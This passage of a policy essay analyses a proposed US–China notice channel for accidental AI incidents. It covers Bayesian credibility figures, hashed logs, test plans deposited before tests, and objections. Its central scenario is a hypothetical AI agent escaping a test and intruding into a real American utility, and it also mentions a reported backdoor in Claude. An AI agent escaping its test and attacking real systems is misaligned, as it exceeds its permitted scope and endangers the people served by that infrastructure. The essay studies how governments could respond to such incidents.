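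The statement raises their belief by only eight points, but it is still worth sending because silence would make them more suspicious. On the same figures, Beijing stays silent in seven of the accidents and 12 of the attacks, so the chance of an accident after silence is seven in 19, or about 37%.

Now suppose that Beijing has to support its statement with evidence that the Americans can check, and that it could produce such evidence in only 10% of deliberate cases. The number of false statements falls from 18 to three. The calculation becomes 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. Evidence matters even more when relations are bad:

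| Belief in an accident beforehand | After a bare statement | After a statement with checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 95% |
| 30% | 39% | 79% |

An honest sender may not always have the evidence. If Beijing could produce it in only 45% of real accidents, rather than 90%, belief would still rise from 70% to about 91% whenever it did. The evidence needs to be much harder for a guilty sender to produce than for an innocent one.

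By this standard, some obvious evidence is weak. The login times in the specimen notice would match the utility's own logs, but this would show only that the sender knows what the agent did, which a government that had ordered the intrusion would also know. Proof that the company can stop the agent on command is weak for a similar reason, because an attacker could do the same.

A notice is more persuasive if it reveals something an attacker would want to keep. If it lists a hidden account that the utility had not found, Beijing gives up a way back into the network. If it lists every such account, and American investigators search for weeks without finding another, the claim of an accident becomes much more plausible, though an attacker might still reveal two accounts to protect a third. The list reveals nothing about the Chinese model, because the accounts are in the American utility's system.

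Cryptography can help protect the logs. A *hash* is a short digital fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The company can send the fingerprint on Saturday and keep the log secret. If it later shows the log to an investigator both governments trust, a matching fingerprint will prove that nobody has edited the log since Saturday, although the company could have falsified it before then. The company can also fingerprint each entry separately and then reveal only the entries about Texas.

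The best evidence that an incident was accidental would date from before it happened. A developer could deposit a fingerprint of each test plan with a neutral body before the test began. If an agent escaped, the developer could reveal only that test's plan and use the fingerprint to show that it had told the agent to attack a simulated network. A state could deposit a false plan as cover, but it would have to do so before the attack, and the plan would still have to fit what the victim found in its logs. The two governments would also have to agree on the neutral body, which could be difficult because they no longer agree even about the World Health Organization.

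### Objections and replies

A government could use the channel as cover by attacking a power grid and reporting an accident to slow the response. But governments can already deny attacks without a channel, and a false notice with checkable details is riskier than a false denial at a press conference. The receiver would also learn to discount notices if the sender kept reporting similarly convenient accidents. The objection is strongest for a first attack, when the sender has a clean record and the defenders may lose an hour deciding whether to believe the notice. The rules should state that a notice never obliges the victim to stop defending itself.

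Notices may also expose weaknesses. If an American AI agent had entered a Chinese utility through a flaw in widely used software, a full account would give Beijing a way into every other system running that software. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. In a 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the Ministry of State Security has access to such reports.

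The first notice can describe what the agent did and which accounts to close, and leave out the flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. This would leave the victim less protected, so the sender should at least say which machine to disconnect. Xiao would include vulnerability reports in a communication mechanism, but they are a bad place to begin because each side could easily read one as an accusation. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

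Critics could also say that a channel excuses recklessness, much as Chinese officials say that hotlines encourage American patrols. A laboratory might test dangerous agents less carefully if it expected diplomats to apologise on its behalf. The joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose would help, because the sender would later have to explain what it had changed. Chinese state television's second condition for talks was similar. It said Washington should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, and suggested investigations and outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI over Hugging Face.

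Punishment makes companies more careful but also gives them a reason to hide incidents. A sensible compromise would protect a company from penalties based on what it reports promptly and honestly, but not from penalties for the carelessness that caused the incident. Prosecutors would then have to prove carelessness from other evidence, and some careless companies would escape punishment.

False alarms are a more ordinary danger. An engineer may mistake a test for an escape, or a government may send so many cautious notices that nobody reads them. Jiang's category of "still under investigation" lets a sender warn early without claiming too much, and a standard form for withdrawing a notice would make mistakes less embarrassing. How sure a sender needs to be should depend on what the receiver will do. The Texas utility would lose a morning if a false alarm led it to check its chemical dosing,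 but a false alarm about missile-warning software could put nuclear forces on alert, so officials should confirm any notice of that kind with a call.

The last objection is that nobody in Beijing will answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions the value of the existing military line for this reason, AsiaOne reports. Freeman writes that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until their leaders have chosen a response, which "may take days if not longer". Ruhl accepts that Beijing has ignored such lines but thinks this strengthens the case for building a habit of using them.

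A written notice reduces the problem because the receiver can use it before being ready to talk. If Chinese leaders approved a few replies in advance, such as "received" and "we are investigating", a junior officer could send them without guessing at the official position. Chan makes the related point that an official dialogue needs a "green light from the top" in Beijing. Permission to confirm receipt would be a small request to make of Xi, and Washington could check whether he had granted it by sending a test message on a night with no crisis.
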